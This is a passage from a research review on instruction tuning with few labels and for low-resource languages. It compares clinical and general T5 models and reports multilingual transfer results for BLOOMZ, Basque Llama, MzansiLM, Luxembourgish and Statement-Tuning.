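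Instruction tuning itself added 1.7 points over ordinary T5 on RadQA, 0.4 on CLIP, and almost nothing on the articles. These small gains are consistent with Tk-Instruct's learning curves for tasks with thousands of labels.

The MIMIC model may lead partly because its pretraining text and the clinical test sets came from the same collection of one hospital's notes. Lehman and colleagues removed the notes of RadQA and CLIP patients before pretraining, so the model wasn't trained on those test notes, but it was trained on millions of others with the same templates and abbreviations. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting to this source, and found that clinical T5 models did worse than the alternatives when the domain changed. A hospital that pretrains a model on its own notes would keep the advantage of a shared source, but one that downloads a model trained on MIMIC may not.

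### When clinical pretraining pays for itself

Lehman and colleagues make an economic case for clinical pretraining. Processing a token during training takes about six operations per parameter, and processing one in use takes two. A small clinical model with $P_c$ parameters, pretrained on $T_{\text{pre}}$ tokens, therefore costs more at first but less each time the hospital uses it than a larger general model with $P_g$ parameters. Leaving aside fine-tuning and differences in vocabulary, the total costs are equal after

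$$T = \frac{3 P_c\, T_{\text{pre}}}{P_g - P_c}$$

tokens of use. For Clinical-T5-Large (770 million parameters and 38 billion tokens of pretraining) and T5-XL (3 billion parameters), this comes to about 39 billion tokens. The University of Florida's health system records about 15 billion tokens of notes a year, so a model that read each note once would take roughly two and a half years to recover its cost.

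This argument depends on a general model needing to be four times as large to match the clinical one. Flan-T5 scored within a few points of the clinical model at the same size. If a hospital considers that close enough, the clinical model's only saving is that its vocabulary produces 12% fewer tokens. By the same arithmetic, it would then have to process about 950 billion tokens to offset its pretraining, which would take more than 60 years at Florida's rate.

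That calculation matters only to an organisation that plans to pretrain its own model. Researchers can download Clinical-T5 once they complete the required training and sign a data-use agreement, so they are choosing between two models that someone else has already paid to pretrain.

### Sixteen or 64 labelled examples

Brokman and Kavuluru (2024), in *How Important is Domain Specificity in Language Models and Instruction Finetuning*, compared the two approaches with far fewer labels. Their models had to extract relations from biomedical articles, such as links between chemicals and the diseases they cause (the CDR dataset) and combinations of drugs (the DCE dataset). An answer counted as correct only if the model got the relation and every name in it right.

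The team fine-tuned each model on 16 examples, 64 examples or the full training set, and averaged the 16- and 64-example runs over five random selections. The table shows F1 scores for the largest T5 models and the smallest BART models. In-BoXBART is a BART model instruction-tuned on 32 biomedical tasks, and BioBART is a BART model pretrained further on biomedical articles.

| Model | CDR, 16 | CDR, 64 | CDR, all | DCE, 16 | DCE, 64 | DCE, all |
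|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 33.9 | 37.7 | 50.8 | 25.7 | 42.4 | 47.6 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 35.9 | 38.4 | 50.4 | 27.4 | 45.1 | 48.9 |
| SciFive-Large | 22.7 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 46.1 |
| BART-Base | 17.6 | 27.4 | 36.1 | 8.9 | 30.6 | 38.5 |
| In-BoXBART | 21.4 | 28.9 | 36.4 | 10.4 | 26.7 | 45.1 |
| BioBART-Base | 29.0 | 33.1 | 38.0 | 8.9 | 24.1 | 41.8 |

Brokman and Kavuluru compared Flan-T5 with T5 across three model sizes, two datasets and two small training sets. Flan-T5 won nine of the 12 comparisons and tied one, but its two losses were large (5.5 and 11.8 points), and the average difference was almost zero. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that instruction tuning consistently helped when labels were few. At the largest size, Flan-T5 won all four comparisons, by an average of 1.8 points. That is far below the gain of almost nine points that multi-task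 training gave T5 on general datasets with 20 to 70 labels. The gain may be smaller here because extracting lists of relations has little in common with most of Flan's training tasks.

SciFive's poor results are too erratic to support a general conclusion against biomedical pretraining. Its CDR score fell from 22.7 with 16 labelled examples to 5.9 with 64. More labels shouldn't make a model so much worse, so the fine-tuning was probably unstable. On CDR, biomedical pretraining seemed to help BioBART, which beat ordinary BART by 11.4 points with 16 labels. It also beat In-BoXBART, even though In-BoXBART had already been trained to find the chemical and disease names in that dataset. But on DCE with 64 labels, both biomedical versions of BART did worse than ordinary BART.

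They also suggest that 32 biomedical tasks helped about as much as Flan's 1,836 general ones. In the four small-sample tests, In-BoXBART gained an average of 0.7 points over its base model, and Flan-T5-Large gained 1.8. Because the results are so uneven and the base models differ, the comparison can't establish that biomedical tasks are more efficient, but it makes a larger biomedical collection worth trying.

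### How close the pretraining text must be

"Medical text" can mean journal articles or clinical notes, and the difference has a large effect. In *Pretraining effective T5 generative models for clinical and biomedical applications*, Althabiti, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained five T5 models of 220 million parameters from scratch, four of which appear below. ChemProt and DDI test relation extraction from biomedical text, and the other three tasks use clinical notes.

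| Pretraining text | Tokens | MedNLI | RadQA | CLIP | ChemProt | DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article abstracts | 4.5B | 80.2 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| MIMIC notes | 2B | 86.4 | 72.1 | 65.5 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| Notes and abstracts | 6.5B | 86.5 | 72.3 | 68.0 | 77.6 | 81.5 |
| Notes, abstracts and full articles | 20B | 84.4 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 83.7 |

The model trained on notes beat the one trained on abstracts by 6.2 points on MedNLI and 9.1 on RadQA, with less than half as much text. Adding full articles tripled the combined corpus but lowered the scores on clinical tasks. Vocabulary may explain part of the gap between the notes and abstracts models, since the abstracts model was the only one of these four without a vocabulary built from clinical notes. But a clinical vocabulary didn't always help. A fifth model, trained on both notes and abstracts with a vocabulary built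 from the abstracts, scored 74.5 on RadQA, better than any model in the table.

These results complicate the finding that clinical pretraining hurts performance on non-clinical text. The notes-only model did slightly better than the abstracts-only model even on ChemProt and DDI. Althabiti and colleagues also tested an earlier notes-only T5 from Lehman's team, which scored just 52.3 on ChemProt and 64.3 on DDI. They point out that it trained for fewer steps and used a vocabulary without capital letters. Some of the weakness on articles may therefore be specific to particular models. Missing capitals can't explain all of it, because the larger model that did poorly on articles in the Flan-T5 comparison had capitals in its vocabulary.

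The study by Althabiti and colleagues shows which clinical text to train on, but not whether the resulting model is better than an instruction-tuned general model, because they didn't test Flan-T5.

Medical mT5 is the multilingual model mT5 with continued pretraining on medical text in several languages. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) compares it with mT5, SciFive and Flan-T5, using the same training settings for all of the text-to-text models. The comparison with mT5 isolates the effect of the medical text. The comparison with Flan-T5 is harder to interpret because the two models also differ in their general pretraining and the languages it covered.

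### Flan-T5 with almost no clinical labels

Prompting matters most when a hospital has no training set. In *Large Language Model–Supported Identification of Intellectual Disabilities in Clinical Free-Text Summaries*, Edwards, Pardiñas and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of intellectual disability in summaries of psychiatric patients. The summaries often mentioned an IQ score or a special school instead of naming the condition. An expert spent about ten hours labelling 314 of them and found 29 positive cases.

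The team prompted Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) and LLaMA 2 (70 billion). The models either classified the whole summary or first extracted the relevant evidence and then classified the extract. Some prompts added a definition of intellectual disability, one solved example for each answer, or both. The table gives F1 scores for the positive class.

| Method | Flan-T5 | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
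| Whole summary, question only | 0.767 | 0.127 |
| Whole summary, definition and examples | 0.769 | 0.212 |
| Extract first, definition and examples in both steps | 0.863 | 0.331 |
| Same extracts, classified by a person | 0.867 | 0.707 |

In its best automatic run, Flan-T5 found 22 of the 29 patients (recall 0.758) with no false positives (precision 1.00). LLaMA 2's best automatic score with any combination of prompts was 0.449.

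Edwards and colleagues credit instruction tuning and the medical datasets in Flan's training collection, but their comparison can't separate these from the other differences between the models. Flan-T5 has an encoder and LLaMA 2 doesn't, and the two models also differ in size and pretraining text. They could have isolated the effect of tuning by also testing the T5 model that Flan-T5 started from. Including a clinical model would have shown whether pretraining on clinical notes could do as well.

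The best score also came from trying 20 combinations of input and prompt on the same 314 summaries, with Flan-T5's F1 ranging from 0.221 to 0.863. Running the method took only one solved example per answer, but finding out which version worked needed more labelled summaries. A hospital could safely have used the simplest prompt on the whole summary, which scored 0.767 without any examples. Searching for "IQ" and "mental handicap" scored 0.845, but it took an expert about two hours, while the automatic method took five minutes.

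With only 29 positive cases, a few labelling errors could change these scores noticeably. The team re-examined seven patients whom only the expert had marked as positive, and found no evidence of intellectual disability in three of them. Genetic data provided a check that didn't depend on the labels. Among patients with schizophrenia, those flagged by the automatic method had higher odds of carrying new mutations in genes linked to developmental disorders (odds ratio 15.7, 95% confidence interval 3.6 to 57.5), but this estimate is based on three mutations in 16 patients.

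*Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024) covers more models and makes a better case for instruction tuning, because it includes untuned and clinical T5s. On two medical classification datasets, the largest Flan-T5 and T0 models scored highest. Most of the models that did worse than random guessing were base or clinical T5s. Pretraining on clinical notes doesn't teach a model to answer a question in the requested form, so it is of little use to someone who can only use prompting.

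### Newer models and the wider literature

Comparisons with more recent general models often have the same imbalance as those from 2023. *Detecting HIV Related Stigma in Clinical Narratives Using Large Language Models* (2026) used 1,332 sentences that experts had labelled with four kinds of stigma. GatorTron scored best, with a micro F1 of 0.62, ahead of GPT-OSS-20B, an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA and MedGemma-27B, a medical model. The three larger models worked from prompts, with or without examples, while an encoder like GatorTron has to train on labels before it can classify anything. The result can help a hospital choose between prompting and training, but it doesn't show which model would be better with the same labels. The three larger models are also small by current standards.

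*Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) reviews 65 studies published from 2020 to the third quarter of 2024. Fine-tuning was the most common approach, used in 35 studies, while 17 used prompting. More than 80% of the studies used English data. The review reports that language models consistently beat older machine-learning methods, but it counts BERT and its clinical versions as large language models, so this result doesn't show whether general or clinical pretraining works better.

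### Conditions that favour each investment

A hospital has good reason to start with a clinical model if it has a few hundred labels and its notes resemble those the model was trained on. Lehman and colleagues found the widest gap between clinical and general pretraining on RadQA and CLIP when they kept only 5% or 10% of the labels (about 240 to 480 questions for RadQA). But the general models in that experiment had no instruction tuning, so the clinical models' lead over a fine-tuned Flan-T5 might be smaller. For classification or finding a passage in a report, BioClinRoBERTa is a stronger choice than any of the clinical T5s, and it has fewer parameters than the large clinical T5s.

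Instruction-tuned general models have done better than models trained on clinical text when users had no labels to train on, or when the text was unlike the notes the clinical model was trained on. They are also the practical choice for a developer who has to serve several hospitals or process journal articles as well as notes. With 16 to 64 labelled examples and an unusual output format, neither kind of model has been reliable enough to choose without testing.

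A hospital could also combine instruction tuning with training on clinical text. Lehman and colleagues proposed developing instruction-tuned models for clinical text, and Brokman and Kavuluru suggested drawing on BigBIO, a collection of more than 100 labelled biomedical datasets. Adding general instructions to LLaMA's specialist training helped most when each task had only a handful of labels, so a hospital with many small labelled datasets would be a sensible place to test the combination.

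## Languages with little training data

A shortage of text in a language is a more basic problem than a shortage of labels. FLAN's instruction tuning built on what its base model had already learned from a vast amount of English text, and many languages have no comparable amount. For *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) gathered public text in South Africa's eleven official written languages. After cleaning it, they had 320 million training tokens of isiZulu but only 819,000 of isiNdebele, which has about a million native speakers. FLAN's instruction tuning alone used 300 times as much text as they had in isiNdebele.

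A model trained on little text in a language may break its words into fragments, mix it up with a similar language that has more training data, or correctly interpret sentences that it couldn't generate. FLAN had a mild form of this last problem, as it translated into English better than out of it. Labels and instructions can do little to correct such weaknesses. The studies below test how much of the benefit of instruction tuning carries over from English to other languages, and how well a model must already handle a language for this to happen.

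### BLOOMZ, mT0 and a few dozen examples

In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues extended T0's approach to two multilingual base models, BLOOM (up to 176 billion parameters) and mT5 (up to 13 billion). They tuned some versions on P3, T0's English collection. For others they built xP3, which adds 30 multilingual datasets and covers 46 languages, though 39% of it is English. The versions tuned on xP3 are called BLOOMZ and mT0.

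Fine-tuning BLOOM on English tasks alone raised its sentence-completion scores in other languages by more than 50%, and fine-tuning on the multilingual xP3 dataset raised them further. BLOOM had scored close to chance before fine-tuning, so part of the gain probably came simply from learning to handle the prompts, as with T0.

Tuning even improved natural language inference in Thai, a language BLOOM's developers had not meant to include. The team estimated that Thai made up 0.006% of the pretraining text, or about 20 million tokens. A model might beat chance on this task with very little understanding, for example based on how much two sentences overlap, but the team checked for such clues and thought them too weak to explain the result.

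All the instructions in xP3 are in English, even when the text they apply to isn't, so a second version uses machine-translated instructions. The table gives average accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual inference test on which guessing scores 33%.

| Model | Instructions in training | English test prompts | Machine-translated prompts | Human-translated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | English | 53.0 | 37.6 | 40.4 |
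| BLOOMZ | English and translated | 49.0 | 41.2 | 43.9 |
| mT0 | English | 48.2 | 39.3 | 45.0 |
| mT0 | English and translated | 51.3 | 41.7 | 46.9 |

On one task, BLOOMZ scored more than 12 points lower when the instruction was in the same language as the text, as most speakers would write it, than when it was in English. Training on translated instructions recovered about a quarter of that loss but made English prompts work less well. On the other three tasks, machine-translated prompts lowered BLOOMZ's scores by less than three points.

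Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) later studied how many languages the tuning data need to include. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, they used Google Translate to translate 4,640 English chatbot-style examples into 11 other languages, then tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on different mixtures. A larger PaLM 2 compared each model's answers with those of a model tuned only on the test language. A score of 50% means the two were equally good.

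Replacing just 40 of the English examples with examples in other languages clearly improved the answers in those languages. A similarly small share of non-English examples also improved answers in six languages that were missing from the tuning data. With the total number of examples fixed, adding languages one at a time raised the average score on missing languages to almost 50% at three or four languages, after which it levelled off. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, that one model tuned on several languages did at least as well as a separate model for each, given the same computation.

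The 12 languages were missing only from the tuning data; all were among the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, also found that two or three tuning languages were enough, but that transfer was limited by how much of the target language was in the pretraining data. Shaham and colleagues found no significant link between transfer and the amount of pretraining data in the tuning language. This doesn't conflict with the finding by Kew and colleagues, which concerns the target language.

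### Eighteen ways to teach a model Basque

The most systematic evidence comes from Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*. Basque has about a thousandth of English's presence in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and had no good instruction dataset. The team began from three versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

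- the base model
- a "Basque base", which they made by continuing the base model's pretraining on Basque text
- Meta's instruct version, which had been tuned mainly for English and other large languages

The researchers trained these Llama models on combinations of three resources. The first was 4.3 million Basque documents, about 3.5 billion tokens. The second was a million English instructions with answers, for which Llama's instruct version generated both sides of the conversation. The third was a Basque translation of those instructions by the Basque base model. Using only Llama to produce the instruction data avoided the common problem of a model improving because its training data came from a stronger one.

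After removing redundant combinations, the team had 18 models. They tested these on 14 Basque benchmarks, with five solved examples in each prompt. They also ran an "arena", where 1,680 Basque speakers compared pairs of answers to their own questions and recorded 12,890 preferences. Each cell below gives average benchmark accuracy, then the arena score, where 1,000 is the average across models. The base models have no arena score because they can't hold a conversation.

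| Further training | From base | From Basque base | From instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 61.4 | 51.8 / 722 |
| Basque instructions | 52.9 / 896 | 59.6 / 991 | 56.8 / 918 |
| Both sets of instructions | 54.3 / 915 | 61.0 / 1008 | 57.5 / 936 |
| Basque text | (the Basque base) | | 62.7 / 942 |
| Basque text, English instructions | 60.9 / 1017 | 59.4 / 1005 | 64.2 / 1038 |
| Basque text, Basque instructions | 59.0 / 985 | 59.5 / 982 | 63.7 / 1050 |
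| Basque text, both sets | 61.2 / 1025 | 60.7 / 1022 | 64.2 / 1050 |

Adding Basque text to the training mixture helped most. When it was added to the English and Basque instructions, the instruct model improved by 6.7 points on the benchmarks and 114 points in the arena. With Basque text in the mixture, English instructions alone did nearly as well as both sets together, so a developer who has text but no instructions in a language can get nearly as good results without translating any instructions.

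The instruct model trained on Basque text without instructions scored 62.7% on the benchmarks, only 1.5 points below the best model, but trailed that model by about 100 points in the conversational arena. Sainz and colleagues attribute the gap to the model forgetting some of its ability to follow instructions while it learned Basque. Multiple-choice tests with solved examples barely detect this kind of loss. They are also a poor measure of what instruction tuning adds, since the Basque base model scored higher on them before instruction tuning than after.

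Starting from the instruct version won under every combination that included Basque text. With both sets of instructions, it led the other two starting points by 3.0 and 3.5 points on the benchmarks. Its arena lead is smaller than it looks. Under the team's scoring formula, a model that leads by $\Delta$ points should win a share of comparisons equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/400}}$$

so the lead of 25 points over the model trained from base means winning about 52% of the time. The margin was wider with Basque instructions alone, at 65 points, or 54%.

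Sainz and colleagues take this as evidence that a well-instructed English model is a better starting point than a model that has to learn the language and instruction-following together. The model that started from the instructed one scored 8 and 9 points higher on two reading-comprehension tests than the model trained from base on the same data, but no higher on grammar and almost no higher on general facts. Reading comprehension therefore seems to have carried over from English, while grammar seems to have come from the Basque text in both models. This distinction is only approximate, because the model with the instructed start also led by almost five points on questions from Basque proficiency exams.

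Meta's tuning was also much more elaborate than training on a million generated instructions. Earlier researchers had found that training base Llama on such instructions roughly reproduced the instruct version in English, but in Basque this method did not match it. It is unclear from the study whether any English instruction tuning would have helped, or only tuning as extensive as Meta's.

Adapting the instruct version with Basque text and both sets of instructions lowered its average by about 2.5 points in English and nearly four in Spanish, which most Basque speakers also use. At 70 billion parameters, training on Basque text and English instructions raised the benchmark average from 67.6% to 76.5%. In the arena, the resulting model came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024.

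Basque had 3.5 billion tokens of text, and Llama 3.1 could already write it, though poorly. Sainz and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for languages with much less text.

### A small model for South African languages

Lombard and colleagues trained MzansiLM, a decoder-only model with 125 million parameters, from scratch on 3.8 billion tokens, 84% of them Afrikaans or English. They then compared three kinds of fine-tuning: a separate model for each task and language, one model per task covering all its languages, and a single model instruction-tuned on all tasks and languages, using about 63,000 training examples.

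| Task and measure | Language | One task, one language | One task, all languages | All tasks, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (F1) | isiXhosa | 73.2 | 78.5 | 50.9 |
| News topics (F1) | English | 63.5 | 60.8 | 49.2 |
| Finding names (F1) | isiXhosa | 48.4 | 24.8 | 13.6 |
| Finding names (F1) | isiZulu | 26.1 | 22.6 | 20.7 |
| Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy) | isiZulu | 37.8 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
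| Writing headlines (ROUGE-L) | isiXhosa | 14.3 | 17.0 | 12.4 |
| Writing headlines (ROUGE-L) | isiZulu | 19.1 | 17.5 | 10.1 |
| Turning data into text (BLEU) | isiXhosa | 20.7 | | 0.0 |

Multi-task instruction tuning came last in every row. Training one model on the same task in several languages helped with isiXhosa news and headlines, where the model could learn from related data, but it halved the isiXhosa score for finding names. The shared model had trained on the same isiXhosa labels as the separate isiXhosa model, so the other languages or the training settings must have lowered the score.

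On SIB-200, a second topic-classification test, instruction tuning appears to do better in isiZulu, scoring 47.2% against 22.0% for the single-language model. But the paper reports identical scores for the two methods in four of the other five languages, which looks like a copying error.

On multiple-choice reading comprehension, which was not in the training mixture, instruction tuning raised accuracy only in the two languages that dominated pretraining. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.1% in Afrikaans and from 27.3% to 29.6% in English. In isiXhosa, it fell from 27.8% to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

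These results are stronger evidence about MzansiLM than about low-resource languages in general. With 2,240 labelled isiXhosa examples of 40 kinds of user request, no version of MzansiLM exceeded about 1% accuracy. AfriBERTa, an encoder-only model of the same size, reached 94.4%, so the labels were clearly good enough to learn from. On isiXhosa reading comprehension, Aya-101, a 13-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model instruction-tuned for 101 languages, scored 65.9%, compared with 41.3% for the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Instruction tuning can therefore work for isiXhosa when both the model and its training cover the language better.

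### When further training made models worse

Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025), in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, compared five ways of using an English-centred model in another language. They applied them to Llama 2 7B, MPT-7B and Phi-2 in Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Burmese and Thai, on seven kinds of task:

- prompting the model in the target language, with solved examples
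- translating the prompt into English and the answer back
- continuing the model's pretraining on text in the target language
- doing the same after giving the model a new tokeniser and new starting vectors for its tokens
- instruction tuning on a machine-translated dataset

All the trained models were tested with solved examples in the prompt and were never fine-tuned on the tasks themselves. Prompting and translating did best in nearly every case, often by a wide margin, and neither was consistently better than the other.

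To find out why training did harm, Toukmaji and Flanigan measured how often a model's output was one of the permitted answers, right or wrong. If $L$ is the set of permitted answers and $\hat{y}_i$ the output for test item $i$, this "valid output recall" is

$$\text{VOR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i \in L)$$

The trained models scored lower on it than the prompted ones and predicted the target-language prompts less well. Toukmaji and Flanigan conclude that training made the models forget both how to learn from examples and some of the language.

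Forgetting is a reasonable explanation for the first loss, but the second is odd, because training on Hausa text should make a model better at predicting Hausa. If it gets worse, the text or the training settings were probably at fault, and Toukmaji and Flanigan limit their conclusion to their own training environment. The same basic approach worked well in the Basque project, which used several billion tokens of carefully filtered text with instructions mixed in. The 2025 comparison is better evidence that careless adaptation can ruin a model than that adaptation doesn't work. It does support trying prompting and translation first, since they take almost no effort, and keeping a trained model only if it beats them.

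### Instructions for Luxembourgish

Translating an English instruction set into a small language requires a translator that can write that language well. Philippy, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *LUXINSTRUCT*, avoided this requirement for Luxembourgish, which has about 400,000 speakers. They found that GPT-4.1 mini could read Luxembourgish reliably but not write it, so they had it select passages from Luxembourgish Wikipedia articles and write an English instruction for each, with the human-written passage as the answer. They created more tasks from news articles and a dictionary. The dataset has about 392,000 examples with instructions in English, French or German and answers in Luxembourgish, plus 146,000 entirely in Luxembourgish.

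In the first of two tests of which instruction language works best, the team fine-tuned six small models and measured how similar their internal representations of Luxembourgish sentences became to those of the same sentences in English, French and German. English and French instructions increased the similarity most. German instructions often did worse than Luxembourgish ones, although German is the closest relative of Luxembourgish. More similar representations don't necessarily make a model more useful.

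The second test did assess written answers, but it used prompting instead of tuning. The team gave Gemma 3 solved examples and had three other models grade its answers to 50 Luxembourgish instructions. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 67.1 for fluency with no examples, 76.4 with eight examples that had Luxembourgish instructions, and 79.9 with eight that had English instructions. Having examples therefore mattered more than the language of their instructions. GPT-4.5 had translated the Luxembourgish instructions, and clumsy translation could explain the gap between the two languages. The paper's claim that cross-lingual instruction tuning improves writing in Luxembourgish still needs to be tested by tuning a model and reading its answers.

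Luxembourgish is close to German, borrows heavily from French, uses the Latin alphabet and has an unusually large online presence for its size. In *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that, with these advantages, it marks a rough upper limit on what small languages can gain from large ones, and that models still handle it poorly.

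One cause is text labelled as the wrong language. The team checked public collections of paired English and Luxembourgish sentences and found that the share of supposed Luxembourgish that was in another language was under 1% in WikiMatrix, 21% in NLLB, 70% in KDE4 and 99% in CCMatrix. A developer who adds translation data without checking it may be training the model on the wrong language.

The choice of training task also matters. A common way to classify topics without labels is to train a model on natural language inference, then ask whether a text implies "This text is about politics". Philippy and colleagues report that this worked poorly for Luxembourgish, whether the inference data were in Luxembourgish or a larger language. Training the model to recognise synonyms and translations from a dictionary worked better. They think inference is too demanding for a model with a weak grasp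 of the language. If so, the tasks that transfer best in English may be poor starting points for languages the model knows less well.

### Encoder-only models and Statement-Tuning

Encoder-only models such as AfriBERTa process text but don't generate it, so they normally need a new output layer and labelled data for each task. Statement-Tuning removes that requirement by turning every possible answer into a statement and training the model to classify statements as true or false. The chosen answer is the one whose statement the model rates most likely to be true. For a sentiment task with two labels, the statements are "This review is positive" and "This review is negative". The method is a form of multi-task fine-tuning in natural language that uses statements instead of instructions.

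In *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models*, Elshabrawy, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied statement-tuning to nine kinds of task in up to 25 languages. They fine-tuned larger generative models on the same data for comparison. The table gives accuracy on four held-out tasks, averaged over languages.

| Model | Parameters | XCOPA (cause and effect) | XNLI (inference) | XStoryCloze (story endings) | XWinograd (pronouns) |
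|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 276M | 65.5 | 47.8 | 73.5 | 54.8 |
| XLM-R Large | 560M | 64.4 | 45.8 | 78.8 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2 | 1.5B | 53.4 | 34.7 | 51.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 68.7 | 45.4 | 69.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 62.2 | 41.7 | 68.3 | 82.7 |

The two encoders matched or beat far larger models on three tasks, which is useful where both text and computing power are scarce. They did little better than guessing on the pronoun task, probably because nothing in their training resembled it. The generative models may also have been able to score higher on XNLI, since BLOOMZ had averaged 53% with English prompts in 2022, though only on languages in its tuning data.

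Accuracy was almost the same on languages included in the tuning data (59.4%) as on those left out (58.2%). On the three tasks where the method worked, tuning on English tasks alone kept 95% to 99% of the accuracy of the 25-language version. These percentages overstate how much of the improvement was kept, because they include the accuracy a model would get by guessing. On XNLI, 95% of a score of about 47% is roughly five-sixths of the gain over chance. The "English" mixture also contained translation data in other languages, and removing that data lowered the scores on every task.

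### Language, model size and translated tests

The studies that found good transfer all used models that had already been trained on a fair amount of text in the target language. For these models, tuning on English instructions or tasks produced most of the possible improvement, and adding a few other languages produced much of the rest. When the model was weak in the target language, as MzansiLM was, tuning on many tasks improved it little or not at all.

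mDeBERTa is only about twice as large as MzansiLM and transferred well, so size alone doesn't explain MzansiLM's results. XLM-R Base is about the same size as mDeBERTa but did much worse, so the quality of pretraining probably matters as much as the number of parameters. MzansiLM was small, had little training text and had to generate its answers, and nobody has varied these three conditions separately for South African languages.

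Translation can also distort the tests. Many multilingual benchmarks, including XNLI, were first written in English. Translating such a test back into English may nearly restore the original wording, which would inflate the translation method's scores in Toukmaji and Flanigan's comparison. Sainz and colleagues found that results on benchmarks originally written in Basque matched Basque speakers' preferences particularly well.

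A model can become more accurate on a test in the target language while largely ceasing to use that language. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), reinforcement learning on Ukrainian mathematics problems raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 54% to 71%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 83% to 0.3%.

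## What models learn during instruction tuning

FLAN's instruction tuning used about one ten-thousandth as much text as its pretraining, yet it raised scores on many held-out tasks by ten points or more. Researchers have proposed four explanations. These matter when labels are scarce because they imply different predictions about how much of the gain will remain once the model has some labelled examples of the target task.

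| Explanation | What tuning adds | Experiment that tests it best |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns to use instructions | A general habit of doing what the prompt describes | Give an instruction that conflicts with the usual task |
| The model learns answer formats | Knowledge of what an acceptable answer looks like | Train on instructions with most of their meaning removed |
| Tuning exposes existing abilities | Access to what pretraining already taught | Train on data that couldn't have taught the abilities |
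| Training tasks resemble the test tasks | Practice on similar examples | Vary the similarity of the training data and when the model sees them |

FLAN gained about twice as much from written instructions as from dataset names. This seems to support the first explanation, but it also fits the second, because an instruction also indicates what kind of answer to write.

### Learning what an answer looks like

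Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions and tested it on the usual 119 held-out tasks. The prompts normally contain a task definition and solved examples, and Kung and Peng altered each part in a separate experiment.

The first experiment reduced the definition of each classification task to its possible answers and deleted the definitions of most other tasks. One task, for instance, asks which of two sentences makes a story implausible, and its whole definition became "Label: 1. Label: 2." The second experiment kept the full definitions but replaced the solved example with one that had the right format but a wrong answer.

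Stripped-down task definitions worked almost as well as full ones. Wrong examples in the prompt worked almost as well as correct ones when the model trained on 50 or fewer instances per task, and correct examples began to help slightly at about 200 instances. Even with these altered prompts, tuning raised the ROUGE-L score from about 22 to about 46.

Kung and Peng then compared the tuned model with a program that picks one of the permitted answers at random. These are the results on classification tasks:

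| Method | Answers in a permitted format | Exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 27% | 12.8% |
| Random guessing | 100% | 42.6% |
| Tuned on one example per training task | 97% | 43% |
| Tuned on 200 examples per training task | | 52% |

With one example per training task, the tuned model did no better than guessing. With 200 examples per task, guessing could still account for about three-quarters of its gain over the untuned model. Low-resource here means few examples of each *training* task, so these results don't describe a model trained on a few labelled examples of the target task.

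In both experiments, the model could work out the task from the part of the prompt left intact. Prompts with stripped definitions still contained two solved examples, and prompts with a wrong example still contained a full definition. Kung and Peng also found that wrong examples in the test prompt lowered the scores, mostly on word analogies. The model therefore used the content of examples when answering, although it hadn't needed correct ones in training.

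Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on 52,000 chatbot-style instructions, relied more on definitions. Removing them from its test prompts lowered its score by 9.6 points on text generation and 3.4 on classification.

The same paper helps explain why T0 scored barely higher than an untuned T5 on these 119 tasks. Only 65% of T0's answers to classification tasks were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose from the permitted labels, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%, so its original score had understated its ability to do the tasks. Kung and Peng didn't report the same test on the untuned T5, which would have shown directly how much of the gain from tuning was due to format.

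### How formats affect access to facts

Learning a format can determine whether a model is able to use something it knows. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested this with made-up countries and capitals, so the model couldn't have learned the facts in pretraining. Most of their detailed tests used Pythia, a small base model with 410 million parameters.

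In the first stage of training, one copy of the model trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B". Another copy trained on the same facts in five forms, including a question and a line of dialogue. In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. The researchers then asked for the new capitals in forms that neither copy had trained on.

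Both copies correctly completed statements about new capitals more than 99% of the time. But when the prompt was a list item ending in a colon ("- Capital of X:"), the statement-only copy was right 0.0% of the time and the five-form copy 97.7%. Training the statement-only copy four times as long on the new facts didn't help.

The facts used for training hardly needed to be relevant or even true. The next table gives average accuracy on two unfamiliar prompts that end in a colon.

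| First-stage training | Accuracy on the new capitals |
|---|---|
| Capitals, as statements only | 1.2% |
| Capitals, in five forms | 98.5% |
| Currencies, in two forms | 94.4% |
| Capitals with wrong answers, in one form | 68.1% |

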